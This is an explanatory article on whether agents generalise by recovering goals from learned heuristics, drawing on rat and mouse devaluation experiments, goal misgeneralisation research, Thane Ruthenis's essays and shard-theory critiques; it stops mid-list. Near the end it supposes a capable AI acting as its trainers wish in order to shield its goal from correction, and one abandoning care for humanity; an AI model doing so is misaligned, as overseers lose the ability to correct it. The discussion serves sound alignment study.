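# Whether agents can generalise learned heuristics by recovering their underlying goals

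## Heuristics, goals and what it means to get one from the other

In goal recovery, an agent infers a goal from the rules of action it has learned and uses that goal to choose new actions. An agent that has practised in one range of situations learns rules that work there. A rat presses a lever that has produced food, and a commuter turns left out of the station without thinking. These rules can fail when circumstances change. An agent that could work out what its rules had achieved might adopt that as its goal and find other ways to reach it. Psychologists approach the question of whether agents can do this through the study of habit, and computer scientists through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The question also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers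 intend, because the answer affects what a capable agent will pursue in situations it wasn't trained on.

The term applies whether the goal guided the agent all along or the inference created it.

### A corridor with a green lamp

Suppose designers train an agent in corridors. Each corridor is a row of tiles, and on each tile the agent can step left or right. The corridors differ in length and in where the agent starts, but the exit is always at the right-hand end, under a green lamp. The agent receives a reward when it leaves. After enough attempts, it steps right on every tile.

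"Reach the exit", "reach the lamp" and "go right" all fit this training. They lead to the same step on every tile of every training corridor, so watching the agent there for longer will not show which one it learned. If the exit is on the left and the lamp is still at the right-hand end, an agent seeking the exit turns left, but an agent seeking the lamp and an agent that simply goes right both go right. To distinguish all three, the designers can hang the lamp halfway along and start the agent between the lamp and the exit. The exit-seeker then walks left, the lamp-seeker walks right and stops at the lamp, and the third agent walks right until it reaches the wall.

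### The terms

The *dynamics* of an environment are the rules by which actions change its state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, represents them as a transition model, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the corridor, stepping right moves the agent one tile to the right unless a wall is in the way. A *policy* is the full mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, usually written π(a | s). The trained agent's policy is π(right | s) = 1 for every tile s. A *reward function* R(s, a) is a numerical score for states or actions, here 1 for the step through the exit and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises expected reward over time.

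A *world model* is what an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) describes it as a learned approximation of the environment's dynamics and rewards that lets the agent plan without acting in the real environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, instead uses the term for the environment's actual transition probabilities. The difference matters for goal recovery because only a world model in the first sense can be wrong about the environment.

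A *heuristic* is a learned rule that maps features of a situation to an action without representing what the action is for. "On any tile, step right" is an example. The definition follows Thane Ruthenis's essay *Value Formation*, which describes a heuristic as a function that takes in part of the agent's picture of the world and recommends actions. The agent follows the rule because training has left it with a tendency that happens to correlate with reward, not because it knows that following the rule will raise the reward. A policy may consist entirely of heuristics, or it may also include planning.

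A *goal* is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that an agent represents and uses to choose among actions. The neuroscience review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* uses the word in nearly the same way, for the internal representation of an outcome that an animal has currently chosen as its target. A goal is different from the reward function used in training, which adjusts the agent's policy from outside and which the agent may never represent. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour also write the inferred goal as a reward function, so the two are easy to confuse.

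An agent with a goal and a world model can choose its action by calculation. In the simplest case, where only the next state matters, it picks the action a with the largest value of

Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · U(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, p̂ is the world model's prediction and U is the score that the goal gives to each outcome. For distant outcomes the agent has to carry the calculation along whole paths. A heuristic skips the calculation. Suppose that someone swaps the agent's controls, so that the command for "right" now moves it left. An agent running on the heuristic keeps issuing the old command and drifts away from the exit. An agent with the goal of reaching the exit, once its world model has caught up with the change, issues the other one.

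### Telling a habit from a goal: the devaluation test

Psychologists can test experimentally whether an action depends on its outcome. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make that food unappealing to it, and then see whether it still presses. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, explains that an animal under goal-directed control should stop because the outcome has lost its value, while one under habitual control should continue because nothing has happened to the action itself.

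Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food regardless of what they did. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever's food in one group and to the free food in a control group. When the lever was returned, with no food on offer, the rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. A general loss of appetite cannot explain this, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were of comparable strength. Because the test provided no food, the rats could not learn during it that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*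 defines goal-directed action in the same terms, using knowledge of what an action causes and the value of what it causes.

How well an animal adjusts to a change can depend on how long it has trained. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final training schedule and the other spent seven. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes of unlimited access to either the flavour it had worked for or the other one. It then had ten minutes with the lever and no reward. Across 27 mice, the briefly trained animals pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. In the overtrained animals, the researchers found no difference between the flavours. A second test kept the drink's value the same but changed the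 effect of the lever. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and any press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got less to drink. In the terms above, the first test changes the value of an outcome and the second changes the dynamics, and the overtrained mice adjusted poorly to both.

When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had tied to habit, overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes again. This suggests that the mice had kept their knowledge of what the lever was for after the habit formed. These experiments are limited as evidence about goal recovery, though, because the mice's goal-directed action came before the habit. Goal recovery starts with the habit and derives a goal from it, and an agent that learned only heuristics may have no earlier goal to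 return to. A devaluation test can show which kind of control is in place at the time of testing, but not how the agent acquired a goal.

The test is also hard to interpret, especially in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failures to induce habits experimentally. Other researchers have since found that many participants keep responding for a food they have just eaten their fill of, and have taken this as a sign that habits form quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) doubted that the food had lost its appeal, since a person who is full may still want it for later. They used money instead, and turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like responding than one day, and most participants adjusted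 their responses to the new value. The devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who did not adjust. The team found the same pattern when it reanalysed data from two earlier studies.

The corridor agent poses the same difficulty. If it keeps walking to the right once the designers have made the exit worthless, it may be following a heuristic, or it may be pursuing the lamp, which nobody devalued. Persistence is evidence of a heuristic only if the tester has devalued whatever the agent was pursuing, and in the corridor we don't know what that was.

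*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action may come from habitual control, goal-directed control or both. Researchers often model goal-directed control as planning with a world model ("model-based" learning) and habit as learning without one ("model-free"). The same work reports that more recent accounts question whether habits are model-free and tie them to repetition alone. Artificial agents have one practical advantage over rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an experimenter can copy a trained machine exactly and use an untreated copy as the baseline.

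### Four steps that can fail separately

Getting from old heuristics to useful new behaviour takes four steps.

The agent has to infer a goal from its heuristics. It might do this by imagining corridors it has never seen and noting which way it is inclined to step. It can fail by settling on the lamp as its goal, or by finding no pattern beyond "I go right". An outside observer can attempt the same inference. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour, given an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward.

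The agent then has to start acting on that goal. It could instead record, as a fact about itself, that stepping right used to get it out of corridors, and keep stepping right. Ruthenis raises this point by asking whether a person's way of folding a blanket reveals something the person values or is only a skill. Ruthenis tentatively concludes that every heuristic counts as a rudimentary value, though this one would be too weak to have much influence. A reader who thinks blanket-folding is only a skill can accept that agents infer the goals behind their habits and still deny that they will want to achieve those goals.

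The agent must then apply the goal where the dynamics or layout differ. Even if its goal of reaching the exit is sound, its behaviour may be useless if its world model places all exits on the right, or if it cannot discover that its controls now work in reverse.

Last, the agent has to turn the goal into new heuristics, because deliberating about its route on every tile is slow. After a few corridors with the exit on the left, it should have a quick rule again, preferably a better one than before. "Step towards the door" would work in both kinds of corridor, while "step left" would fail whenever the exit was on the right.

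### Success for the agent and success for its designers

An agent generalises well by its own standard if it competently brings about some outcome in a new place. It generalises well by its designers' standard only if that outcome is the one they intended. In the corridor with the exit on the left, an agent that walks left and leaves satisfies both standards. An agent that walks straight to the lamp and stops there satisfies only its own, and one that shuffles back and forth satisfies neither.

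*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) names two kinds of failure out of distribution, meaning in situations that differ from those in training in ways that training did not cover. In *capability misgeneralisation*, the agent acts incompetently. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The lamp-seeker meets this condition because it could have walked left. The lamp is a *proxy goal*, one that is correlated with the rewarded outcome in training but may not be elsewhere.

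An agent can improve by one standard and get worse by the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a world model and a learned estimate of reward. A better world model will probably make the agent less clumsy in new environments, but if its reward estimate is biased, the better model can also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that became very good at recovering goals could therefore leave its designers worse off than one that kept its clumsy heuristics.

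### Three views

Whether capable agents will recover goals from their heuristics is disputed. Ruthenis holds that they must, because to cope with unfamiliar environments an agent needs to reverse-engineer its heuristics and combine the goals it finds into fewer, more abstract ones. A rival view, associated with shard theory, is that an agent can carry its heuristics into new situations without any single goal underneath them. Shard theory describes a trained mind as many learned influences that bargain with one another. A third position draws on the psychologist Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), which argues that people construct new beliefs and desires from their habits and instincts, where none existed before, and adopt them because the habits carry useful information.

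## The view that agents must recover goals to cope with unfamiliar environments

Thane Ruthenis argues that capable agents must recover goals in two essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked websites where researchers discuss AI safety. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, from December 2022, argues that an agent trained in sufficiently varied environments will end up pursuing an explicit goal. *Value Formation*, the earlier essay, proposes that the agent gets this goal by studying its own heuristics. His argument needs both claims, because training might instead build the goal in directly, and the agent would then have nothing to recover.

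A *wrapper-mind*, in Ruthenis's usage, is a general-purpose problem-solving procedure attached to a fixed goal. All the agent's knowledge and skills serve this goal, and nothing the agent learns will change it. Opponents of the idea were already using the term, including the blogger nostalgebraist (2022), who had argued against such minds six months earlier in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. Donald Hobson, commenting on that post, described the structure as a fixed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that doesn't depend on the agent's inputs. Ruthenis does not think people are wrapper-minds, but he thinks they can act like them for a time, for instance while trying to earn a first million dollars, and that their goals otherwise drift.

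### Why a varied environment calls for a goal

Ruthenis grants that pursuing an explicit goal is often a poor way to run an agent, because a heuristic that suits its environment often does as well as deliberation and is much faster. A calculator, for example, gets its sums right without having a goal. Even in a complicated environment, a mind made up of many learned influences, as in shard theory, can do well as long as their combined effect stays close to what training rewards. But such a mind is in effect pursuing a proxy for the reward, and if the environments are varied enough, the proxy and the reward will diverge in at least one of them.

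The post concludes that training across enough environments must produce an agent that pursues the rewarded outcome itself. A commenter objected that this was true only by definition, because Ruthenis could put any counterexample down to training that wasn't varied enough. He answered with a narrower argument about memory, which says more about how the agent would work:

1. The environment varies so much that no adequate stock of heuristics would fit in the agent's memory.
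2. The agent therefore keeps meeting situations for which it has no heuristic, and it has to make new ones as it acts.
3. Whatever makes them needs a target, because a heuristic can only be useful *for* something.
4. Training strengthens this generator only when its heuristics earn reward, and they do so reliably only when the target tracks what training rewards.
5. Training that produces a capable generator will therefore also point it at the rewarded outcome, or at something close to it.

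The claim about memory is more plausible in some environments than in others. Suppose that corridors can differ in twenty ways, each with two settings, such as whether the door is on the left or the right. There are then 2²⁰ possible corridors, a little over a million, but the heuristic "step towards the door" might work in all of them. An agent runs out of memory for heuristics only where the right action depends on how the features combine, so that no short rule covers many cases.

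Ruthenis's own example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. He imagines training an agent on stranger and stranger versions of it. In one the race takes place in three dimensions, and in another the boat is a spaceship. Later the agent has to win by designing the fastest boat or training the best pilot. Heuristics for steering round a buoy don't help with designing a hull. The versions have little in common except that winning is rewarded, so an agent whose generator aims at winning can work out what that involves in each new version and make suitable rules. Ruthenis clarifies that an agent aimed at the reward, in his sense, pursues the outcome that the rewards pick out, and he does not expect it to pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

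The commenter pushed back more on the claim that training strengthens only a well-aimed generator, because an agent's own behaviour determines what it gets rewarded for. If a boat circles in a lagoon early in training and scores points, the points strengthen the circling, and the boat may never learn to finish. Ruthenis replied with the example of a boat that does a pointless circle and then wins. The reward for winning strengthens everything the boat did, including the circle, so the habit can survive. But it won't become more elaborate, because a better circle earns nothing extra. Training favours only variations that shorten the circle, since they interfere less with winning.

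This reply explains how a useless habit could persist without growing into a sophisticated aim. It works less well against the original example, in which circling earns points and the agent never discovers that finishing would earn more. Ruthenis answers that training capable of producing general intelligence would have to make the agent curious enough to find such opportunities. He accepts that an agent might understand its training well enough to make its preferred behaviour coincide with reward, but doubts that such an agent could appear before training had built a capable, well-aimed generator of heuristics. Critics respond that skill at making heuristics is useful for any goal, so an agent could acquire it to serve a goal that training never rewarded.

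*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* also claims that the agent would pursue the rewarded outcome and nothing else. It argues that some training episodes will leave the agent with barely enough resources to succeed, so an agent that uses any of them on a second goal will fail. Training then weakens the second goal, and does so more strongly the more resources that goal takes. Goal recovery doesn't depend on this claim, because an agent that inferred five goals from its heuristics and kept all five would still have recovered them.

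Others had argued for wrapper-minds from the requirements of rational choice. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, says a standard reason to expect them is that consistent decision-making seems to imply a single fixed goal. In the later essay, Ruthenis argues instead from how intelligent agents arise. He says that every process known to produce them, including evolution and the training of neural networks, works by small corrections. Such a process keeps altering an agent until its behaviour needs no further correction, and he thinks this leads to an agent with the rewarded goal. He expects the path to be messy and says it may stop halfway, as he thinks it did with humans. The argument does not cover agents produced by other kinds of process.

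### Heuristics that a search cannot read

The memory argument gives the agent a generator and a target without explaining how the target got there. *Value Formation* tries to explain it with a simplified model. The environment is a causal graph, a network of variables in which some influence others. On each turn the agent observes some of the variables, acts on others and receives a reward that depends on the result. Its world model, M, is also a causal graph, and contains things at several levels of description, so that both atoms and spiders can appear in it. In this notation, a heuristic is a function

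h : Mˢ → Aˢ,

where Mˢ is some part of the world model and Aˢ is some of the agent's possible actions.

The story begins with an agent whose heuristics do much better than chance. Ruthenis suggests that they might secure at least half of the available reward. The environment is too complicated for them to do much better, and training has just given the agent a general-purpose search:

GPS : M_t × Mˢ × Mˢ_G → Aˢ_G.

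The search takes the current state of the world model (M_t), the variables to be controlled (Mˢ) and their target values (Mˢ_G). It returns the actions (Aˢ_G) that, according to the world model, will bring the variables as close as possible to those targets. A request might be "ice cream in my hand within three hours". A critic objected that a search for the closest possible match might return a plan to hire a crowd of people to fetch the ice cream. Ruthenis replied that the formula was somewhat misleading. He counts the time and effort spent on planning as part of the problem, so for something minor the search should quickly return an ordinary plan.

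Ruthenis gives several reasons why training wouldn't simply set the search's target to whatever earns the most reward. The world model may have no variable for the thing that training rewards, just as Stone Age people had no concept of a gene although evolution was selecting among their genes. Even if the variable exists, turning it into a usable target may take many small adjustments, and the search contributes nothing until they are complete. The kind of training Ruthenis has in mind keeps only changes that help immediately, so it would not make the early adjustments.

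He puts most weight on what the agent would lose. Each heuristic reflects a regularity that held in training, which Ruthenis writes (with R for the reward function) as

(E → A) → R.

A heuristic reflects the fact that taking a certain action in a certain kind of situation is correlated with higher reward, but the agent stores only the link from situation to action. If training put a search aimed at the reward in control, the search would have to plan without the knowledge stored in the heuristics, and the agent would at first perform worse. A training process that could look ahead might still make this change for the sake of later gains, but a greedy one would not. The account depends on training being greedy, which is a reasonable description of gradient descent. This is the usual method of training neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts a network in whatever direction improves its current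 performance.

The search therefore has to work alongside the heuristics, with access to very little of their content. Ruthenis expects two parts of the agent to have a consistent format by this stage. One is the world model, which the heuristics come to share because pooling information improves prediction (a mouse is less likely to be nearby if a cat is). The other is a channel that carries how strongly each heuristic applies. This *activation strength* is a function D : Mˢ → ℝ, and different heuristics may use different scales, so one that ranges from 30 to 500 will always override one that ranges from 0 to 10. The search has no other way to interpret the heuristics, so it receives something like a hunch, a strong push towards some action without a reason.

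Training could rewrite the agent's opaque heuristics in a readable form, but only one at a time, over many steps each. Or it could make the agent's search better at working out what the heuristics do, a single skill that would apply to all of them. Ruthenis thinks the second course would "plausibly be faster", depending on the details of training. Long episodes favour it, for example, because they give the agent time to use its conclusions. This is a guess, and he says it still needs to be proved that heuristics face no pressure to become legible. One critic doubts that they would stay so opaque, since a preference for simplicity in training might lead them to share machinery. If five heuristics depend on whether the far side of a room is reachable, the agent would do better to calculate that once.

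### How the search works out what a heuristic is for

The agent can begin the search with statistics, recording when each heuristic fires, what it seems to respond to, which heuristics fire together or suppress one another, and what changes in the world model afterwards. Waiting for the right situations to come up is slow, but an agent that can plan can already imagine situations it isn't in. It can therefore test a heuristic on hypothetical cases, see what the heuristic recommends in each, and predict what would happen if it followed the recommendation. Ruthenis suggests that thought experiments in moral philosophy use the same method to investigate people's moral heuristics.

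When a critic said he couldn't picture how this would work in practice, Ruthenis offered an example. A person resting at night in an unfamiliar forest hears crunching nearby and is suddenly alert and ready to fight, without knowing why. Thinking back later, the person notices that the alarm followed a particular kind of sound and that an animal then attacked, and forms a conscious rule about noises at night. By asking why the rule makes sense, the person arrives at the goal of not being surprised by a predator. From that goal the person can derive precautions that the original alarm didn't include, such as watching for strange smells or for movement in tall grass. The person can also teach the rule or plan around it. The alarm itself is little use for either, because it goes off only when the person hears the noise or vividly imagines it. Someone who knows what the alarm is for can also ignore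 it in a forest that certainly has no predators.

The example clearly shows what an agent gains from making a goal explicit, but it is weaker evidence that the goal came from the heuristic. Ruthenis treats the wish not to be ambushed as something the person infers from the urge, though people generally have other reasons to dislike being attacked. The person may be reconnecting a habit with an outcome that already mattered to them, like the mice that had learned what the lever was for before they formed a habit. A better example would use a heuristic whose outcome didn't matter to the agent beforehand.

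How much the search can learn also depends on whether heuristics have short descriptions. Ruthenis expects them to because of the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the conjecture that the world lends itself to certain high-level concepts that many different learners would arrive at. If each heuristic is organised around one such concept, or a few related ones, the search can summarise it by its effect on that concept. For example, an agent may have become skilled at chess for any number of reasons, but its procedures for choosing a move refer only to the board, so "it wins at chess" describes them well.

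The chess example also shows why the search tends to find something short of the reward. Suppose that a heuristic controls a variable x_p, which is one of several influences on a rewarded variable r₁. Training preserved the heuristic because of its effect on r₁. But the heuristic's workings deal only with x_p and the steps leading to it, and take no account of the other influences, x₁ to x₅. To put numbers on this, let r₁ be the sum of all six, let them vary independently and by equal amounts, and let the heuristic set x_p exactly. Its choices then correlate perfectly with x_p and at only 1/√6, or about 0.41, with r₁. A search looking for whatever the heuristic reliably controls will settle on x_p. Seen from inside the agent, the heuristic is best summarised as

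(M → A) → P,

where P is a proxy goal. Ruthenis writes it as a pair ⟨x_i, d_i⟩, a variable and the value at which to keep it.

In the corridor, the rule "on any tile, step right" controls how far right the agent stands. The search might therefore recover the goal of being at the right-hand end, which involves neither the lamp nor the exit. Whether more observation could ever establish which goal underlies a set of behaviours is a separate problem. Ruthenis also assumes, for simplicity, that a heuristic activates more strongly the further its variable is from the target. When a critic questioned this, he said the argument requires only that heuristics favour some states of the world over others.

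### Why the agent would act on what it finds

Ruthenis argues that an agent that has recovered its goals does better in training if it acts on them than if it carries on as before. He calls what a heuristic does in its own setting a contextual behaviour, and the proxy it serves a contextual goal. Because the heuristics together do much better than chance, their combined goals approximate the reward fairly well, and their behaviours approximate those goals. An agent that pursues the goals directly removes one layer of approximation between itself and the reward, and so gets better at what it was already doing.

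He expects this to happen gradually, with the heuristics in control at first. They can set the problem that the search works on, as when a person in pain can think only of how to stop it. They can also bias the search while it runs, as when fear keeps someone from considering certain plans, or override its result, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat. As the search improves, training gives it a larger role, and it begins to choose its own problems. By then the world model includes the behaviours and goals that the search has inferred, so plans can allow for an urge in advance instead of being disrupted by it.

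This argument about averages gives a reason to expect training to favour agents that act on their recovered goals as a whole, but it doesn't show that each goal deserves to be acted on. An agent would also recover a goal from a heuristic that was only a side effect of training.

### Value compilation

At this point the agent has a long list of goals, each tied to its own setting. *Value compilation* combines them into fewer, more abstract ones. Ruthenis thinks a capable agent would have several reasons to do this. Otherwise, different heuristics would steer the search in different directions, and the agent would undo its own work or accept a series of trades that left it worse off overall. Going through the list deliberately before every action would be slow. Training might also build in a tendency to combine goals, since no single one is a good guide to the reward. For unfamiliar environments,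 the most important reason is that specific goals refer to specific things. Someone who has learned only the norms of one small culture would be at a loss among aliens, but someone who cares about satisfying preferences could still make moral judgements there. Ruthenis's critics reject his conclusion that, at the limit, these considerations push every agent towards a single goal.

The main operation, *conjunction*, takes the step that led from behaviours to goals and repeats it at a higher level. Suppose that two heuristics each keep one variable near a target, and that together they keep a third variable, further down the causal chain, within a narrow range. The search makes the third variable the new goal, on the hypothesis that both heuristics were for controlling it, and gives it an activation strength roughly equal to the sum of theirs.

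A person might habitually set the heating to five and, by a separate habit, leave the bedroom window slightly open, which together keep the room at a comfortable temperature. If they conclude that the purpose of both habits was a comfortable temperature, they stop caring about the setting and the window in themselves. In a cold spell they would then close the window, whereas the old habits would leave it open in a freezing room. Compilation helps an agent generalise in this way, but the agent also stops caring about the things it started with.

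Ruthenis illustrates the change with a person who recoils from murder. On reflection, she decides that she recoils from it because she dislikes people dying. She begins to aim directly at the smallest number of deaths, and can now do things she would not have done before, such as killing a serial killer. In another example, a vain man grows up rich and fond of expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that he values high status. He still enjoys the cars and pillows, but only as instances of it, and would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

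The vain man has found another way to get something that his old preferences also served, but the woman has adopted a goal that permits the very act her heuristic opposed. An aversion to killing fits "I must not kill" at least as well as it fits "there should be fewer deaths". Ruthenis treats both cases as the same operation and gives no test for when an abstraction has gone too far. He would also apply the operation repeatedly. From "avoid ambushes", "escape from fights you can't win" and "live where prey is plentiful", an agent might derive "avoid death". It might then combine that with making loved ones happy and gathering resources for the tribe, and arrive at "human prosperity is important". The first step is easy to accept, since death is what the listed dangers have in common, but nothing in a concern for one's own tribe points to humanity in general.

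Often the search will find no common purpose. A person's taste in fruit and opinions about the Oxford comma have no obvious effect in common, so the agent keeps both goals side by side. Ruthenis calls this *disjunction*. It becomes harder when the goals compete for the same actions. The agent can then fall back on activation strengths, treating their sum as a cost and choosing the actions for which

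expected D_i + D_k

is lowest. Ruthenis says that he failed to find a general and compact description of how such conflicts would work out, since much depends on whether the agent can partly satisfy each goal or has to choose between them. If two goals are almost always opposed, the stronger one simply suppresses the weaker.

Decompiling a suppressed goal may still be useful if the goal was compiled from simpler ones. Suppose a desire to smoke conflicts with a stronger concern for health, and the desire arose from two simpler goals, having a way to relax under stress and feeling cool. The agent can *decompile* the desire into these goals and look for another way to combine them, such as carrying a stylish fidget toy, as Ruthenis proposes.

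He also proposes decompilation for cases where a concept fails. Sometimes an agent with a better world model may learn only that a thing has parts. Someone who learns that people consist of atoms can still care whether people are happy without caring about the atoms. But an agent may also learn that the thing it cares about does not exist. A believer who loses faith in God can ask what led them to care about God. If the answer is a wish for a higher purpose or for a place in a community, these earlier goals survive, and the person can look for something else that satisfies them. This works only if the earlier goals did not themselves depend on the discredited idea. If they did, the agent may have to suppress them. An agent that kept only its final, abstract goal and forgot the heuristics behind it would have no earlier goals to return to.

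### Where the process can end up

Ruthenis concedes that the same heuristics can lead to different goals, depending on the order in which the agent combines them. He imagines a person who likes looking at spiders, likes learning about them and wants to flee when one is near, all with equal strength. In a country with few spiders, the urge to flee rarely arises, so the person reads about spiders, looks at pictures of them and comes to hold the general value "I like spiders". When the person moves to a country full of spiders, the fear comes as a shock, and the person either decides to like spiders from a distance or suppresses the fear as an aberration. Someone with the same heuristics who had lived among spiders, and so felt all three from the beginning, might have concluded only that spiders are quite interesting but unnerving.

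He thinks that artificial agents may be less prone to this. In a person, a compiled value becomes a habit itself and takes over the reinforcement that used to maintain its components, which may then fade. In a neural network that no longer changes after training, the original heuristics remain, so the agent can return to them, undo a bad combination and try again. This wouldn't apply to an agent that keeps learning while in use.

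The agent can also make mistakes in this search. It has no independent record of what a heuristic was for, so it cannot be certain that it has inferred the right goal or combined two goals correctly. It may also take shortcuts, and Ruthenis thinks this is how people come to adopt ideologies and religions that offer a finished answer about what to value. Some heuristics also interfere with compilation. They might block any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends, or stop the process altogether. He explains deontologists, who hold to moral rules whatever the consequences, as people who have stopped compiling. Heuristics that can interfere in this way will have a disproportionate influence on the result.

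The final goal therefore depends on the initial heuristics, the structure of the environment, the information the agent encounters and the exact order of events. Ruthenis accepts that this goal "might not even have much to do" with the heuristics that the agent started from. This is a large concession for a theory of goal recovery, because if a persuasive ideology can supply most of the final goal, the agent has hardly recovered that goal from its heuristics, even though the goal will guide it in new environments.

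He also does not expect the agent's goal to match the reward exactly. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* says that more varied training should bring the goal closer to the rewarded outcome, and *Value Formation* gives reasons why the two would still differ. Once the goal agrees with the reward in, say, 95 per cent of cases, training will usually gain more by making the agent better at pursuing that goal than by correcting the goal. A sufficiently capable agent might then act as its trainers wish to protect its goal from further change. The essays are therefore consistent, provided the argument from varied environments shows only that variety brings the goal closer to the reward.

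Ruthenis draws a pessimistic conclusion for AI alignment. Some researchers hope that an AI system given an early heuristic of caring about people would keep that concern as part of its final goal. He fears that the system would instead decide it had only ever liked humanity as an instance of something more abstract, and would give humanity up for something that fit the abstraction better. He would prefer to let the general-purpose search form, erase the heuristics before it can compile them into a goal, and connect it directly to a goal that the designers have chosen. The system would lose the knowledge its heuristics contained, but he expects it to build new ones. Ruthenis therefore argues that ordinary training would lead agents to recover their goals, but if his proposal worked, an agent made in another way could cope with unfamiliar environments without doing so.

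## The view that heuristics can generalise without one underlying goal

Ruthenis's critics agree that a capable agent has to make new heuristics in unfamiliar situations, but they deny that it needs a single fixed goal to do so. Their case draws on shard theory and on a long debate in the comments under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, mostly between Ruthenis and one critic.

That critic complained that the post failed to separate how an agent makes decisions from what those decisions aim at. An agent might decide by consulting a fixed goal, by reflex or through a bundle of competing influences. Good behaviour in training doesn't show how an agent decides or what it aims at, because an agent with a fixed but unrewarded goal could behave perfectly there if it understood what training rewards, and so could an agent with no fixed goal. Yet the way an agent decides affects what it will do outside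 training. Ruthenis replied that he was using behaviour as a starting point, and that at a given level of ability only certain internal structures could produce it. Much of the debate was about whether that is true.

### Shards and how they spread

Shard theory describes learned influences on behaviour, called *shards*, that are each active only in some situations. Its proponents illustrate how a shard grows with the example of a baby that has a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it. Once the baby has a rudimentary world model, it can represent juice that is within reach but out of sight. If it happens to turn round, it sees the juice and the reflex takes over. The reward that follows strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. After many repetitions, the baby turns round whenever its world model places juice behind it. The learned behaviour now covers situations in which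 the original reflex was useless, even though the baby never worked out what the reflex was for.

This view offers a rival account of cases that look like goal recovery. Suppose a person who runs from spiders begins to avoid places where spiders are likely to be. Ruthenis would say that the person noticed the urge, inferred a wish to avoid spiders and acted on it. A critic described such a change as a shard gradually responding to a wider range of inputs. The two accounts differ most clearly over how quickly the avoidance can spread. A person who infers the goal could immediately avoid a place unlike any they had avoided before, while a shard that spreads by reinforcement needs intermediate cases.

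Proponents estimated that most shards optimise for something only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does, and they don't think of shards as small people inside the mind. One sympathetic writer prefers to describe a spectrum, on which simple heuristics can combine into parts that plan for outcomes. Critics of Ruthenis also doubt that planning is separate enough from everything else to control it. They think the heuristics for planning, dealing with people and judging beauty all belong to one network and drive one another. Ruthenis thinks that the search used in planning is a fairly simple algorithm, much the same whatever the goal, and that the complexity lies in the world model it uses. His account of goal recovery depends on this, because the search must be able to examine the heuristics from outside.

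### Problem-solving as a tool for many goals

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an agent's abilities do not need a fixed goal. Someone whose only goal was to get rich might have to learn Portuguese, find a flat in Lisbon and draft a contract. These skills must serve whatever subgoal comes up, so they cannot depend on the ultimate goal. According to nostalgebraist, human abilities are "general and powerful tools" that people apply to one aim after another. In the same post, nostalgebraist argued that values have to be as open to revision as beliefs are, because the things people care about are part of their map of the world, which can change.

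Ruthenis's main critic applied this to the generator of heuristics. A collection of shards could call on the generator when it needed a new rule, store the result and carry on as before. The call might come from a heuristic, such as "in a strange place, work out how to get back to a familiar one". A generator that accepted any subgoal would also be more useful than one tied to a single goal. For example, once an agent has worked out that it must build a fast boat to win a race, thinking about the race will not help it shape the hull.

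Ruthenis did not object to a flexible generator, but replied that training improves it only along with the habit of using it well. For example, a boat might ask the generator for better ways to win in one episode and better ways to go round in circles in another. If only winning earns reward, training on the first episode strengthens both the generator and the boat's tendency to ask it for ways to win. Over many episodes, this should produce a powerful general-purpose generator that the boat uses only for racing. The boat may still ask how to build a hull, as long as it reached that question by considering what would help it win.

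He also asked what an agent without a goal that held everywhere would use the generator for in a place it had never seen. The critic answered that something in the scene would still trigger some of the agent's learned influences, and that its first request might be as modest as "find out what actions I have". An agent whose goal is to win the race is hardly better off, since it doesn't yet know what winning involves there. Early in training it would also be bad at working this out, so an agent that always began with "what would help me win?" might do worse than one that began by trying things at random. Training would then discourage it from always starting with that question.

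Human evolution seems to support the critic. Natural selection shaped human planning, but people can plan for almost any purpose and rarely try to maximise the number of their descendants. The critic suggested that a mutation forcing every plan to serve reproduction might have spread, but that probably no small genetic change would have that effect. Ruthenis pointed out that people had lived as hunter-gatherers for most of their history, which gave evolution plenty of time to act on their planning. The critic replied that, after all that time, people could still plan for other goals. Humans are only one species, and gradient descent may find adjustments that mutation cannot, but the case shows that selection can produce a general problem-solver without making it always pursue what it was selected for.

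### A different aim in every game

The two men came closest to describing the same machine when they discussed an agent that has played thousands of games and can now win at ones it has never seen. Ruthenis described what probably happens inside it:

1. The agent explores the new game and builds a world model of it.
2. A *goal generator* takes in this world model and produces aims suited to the game.
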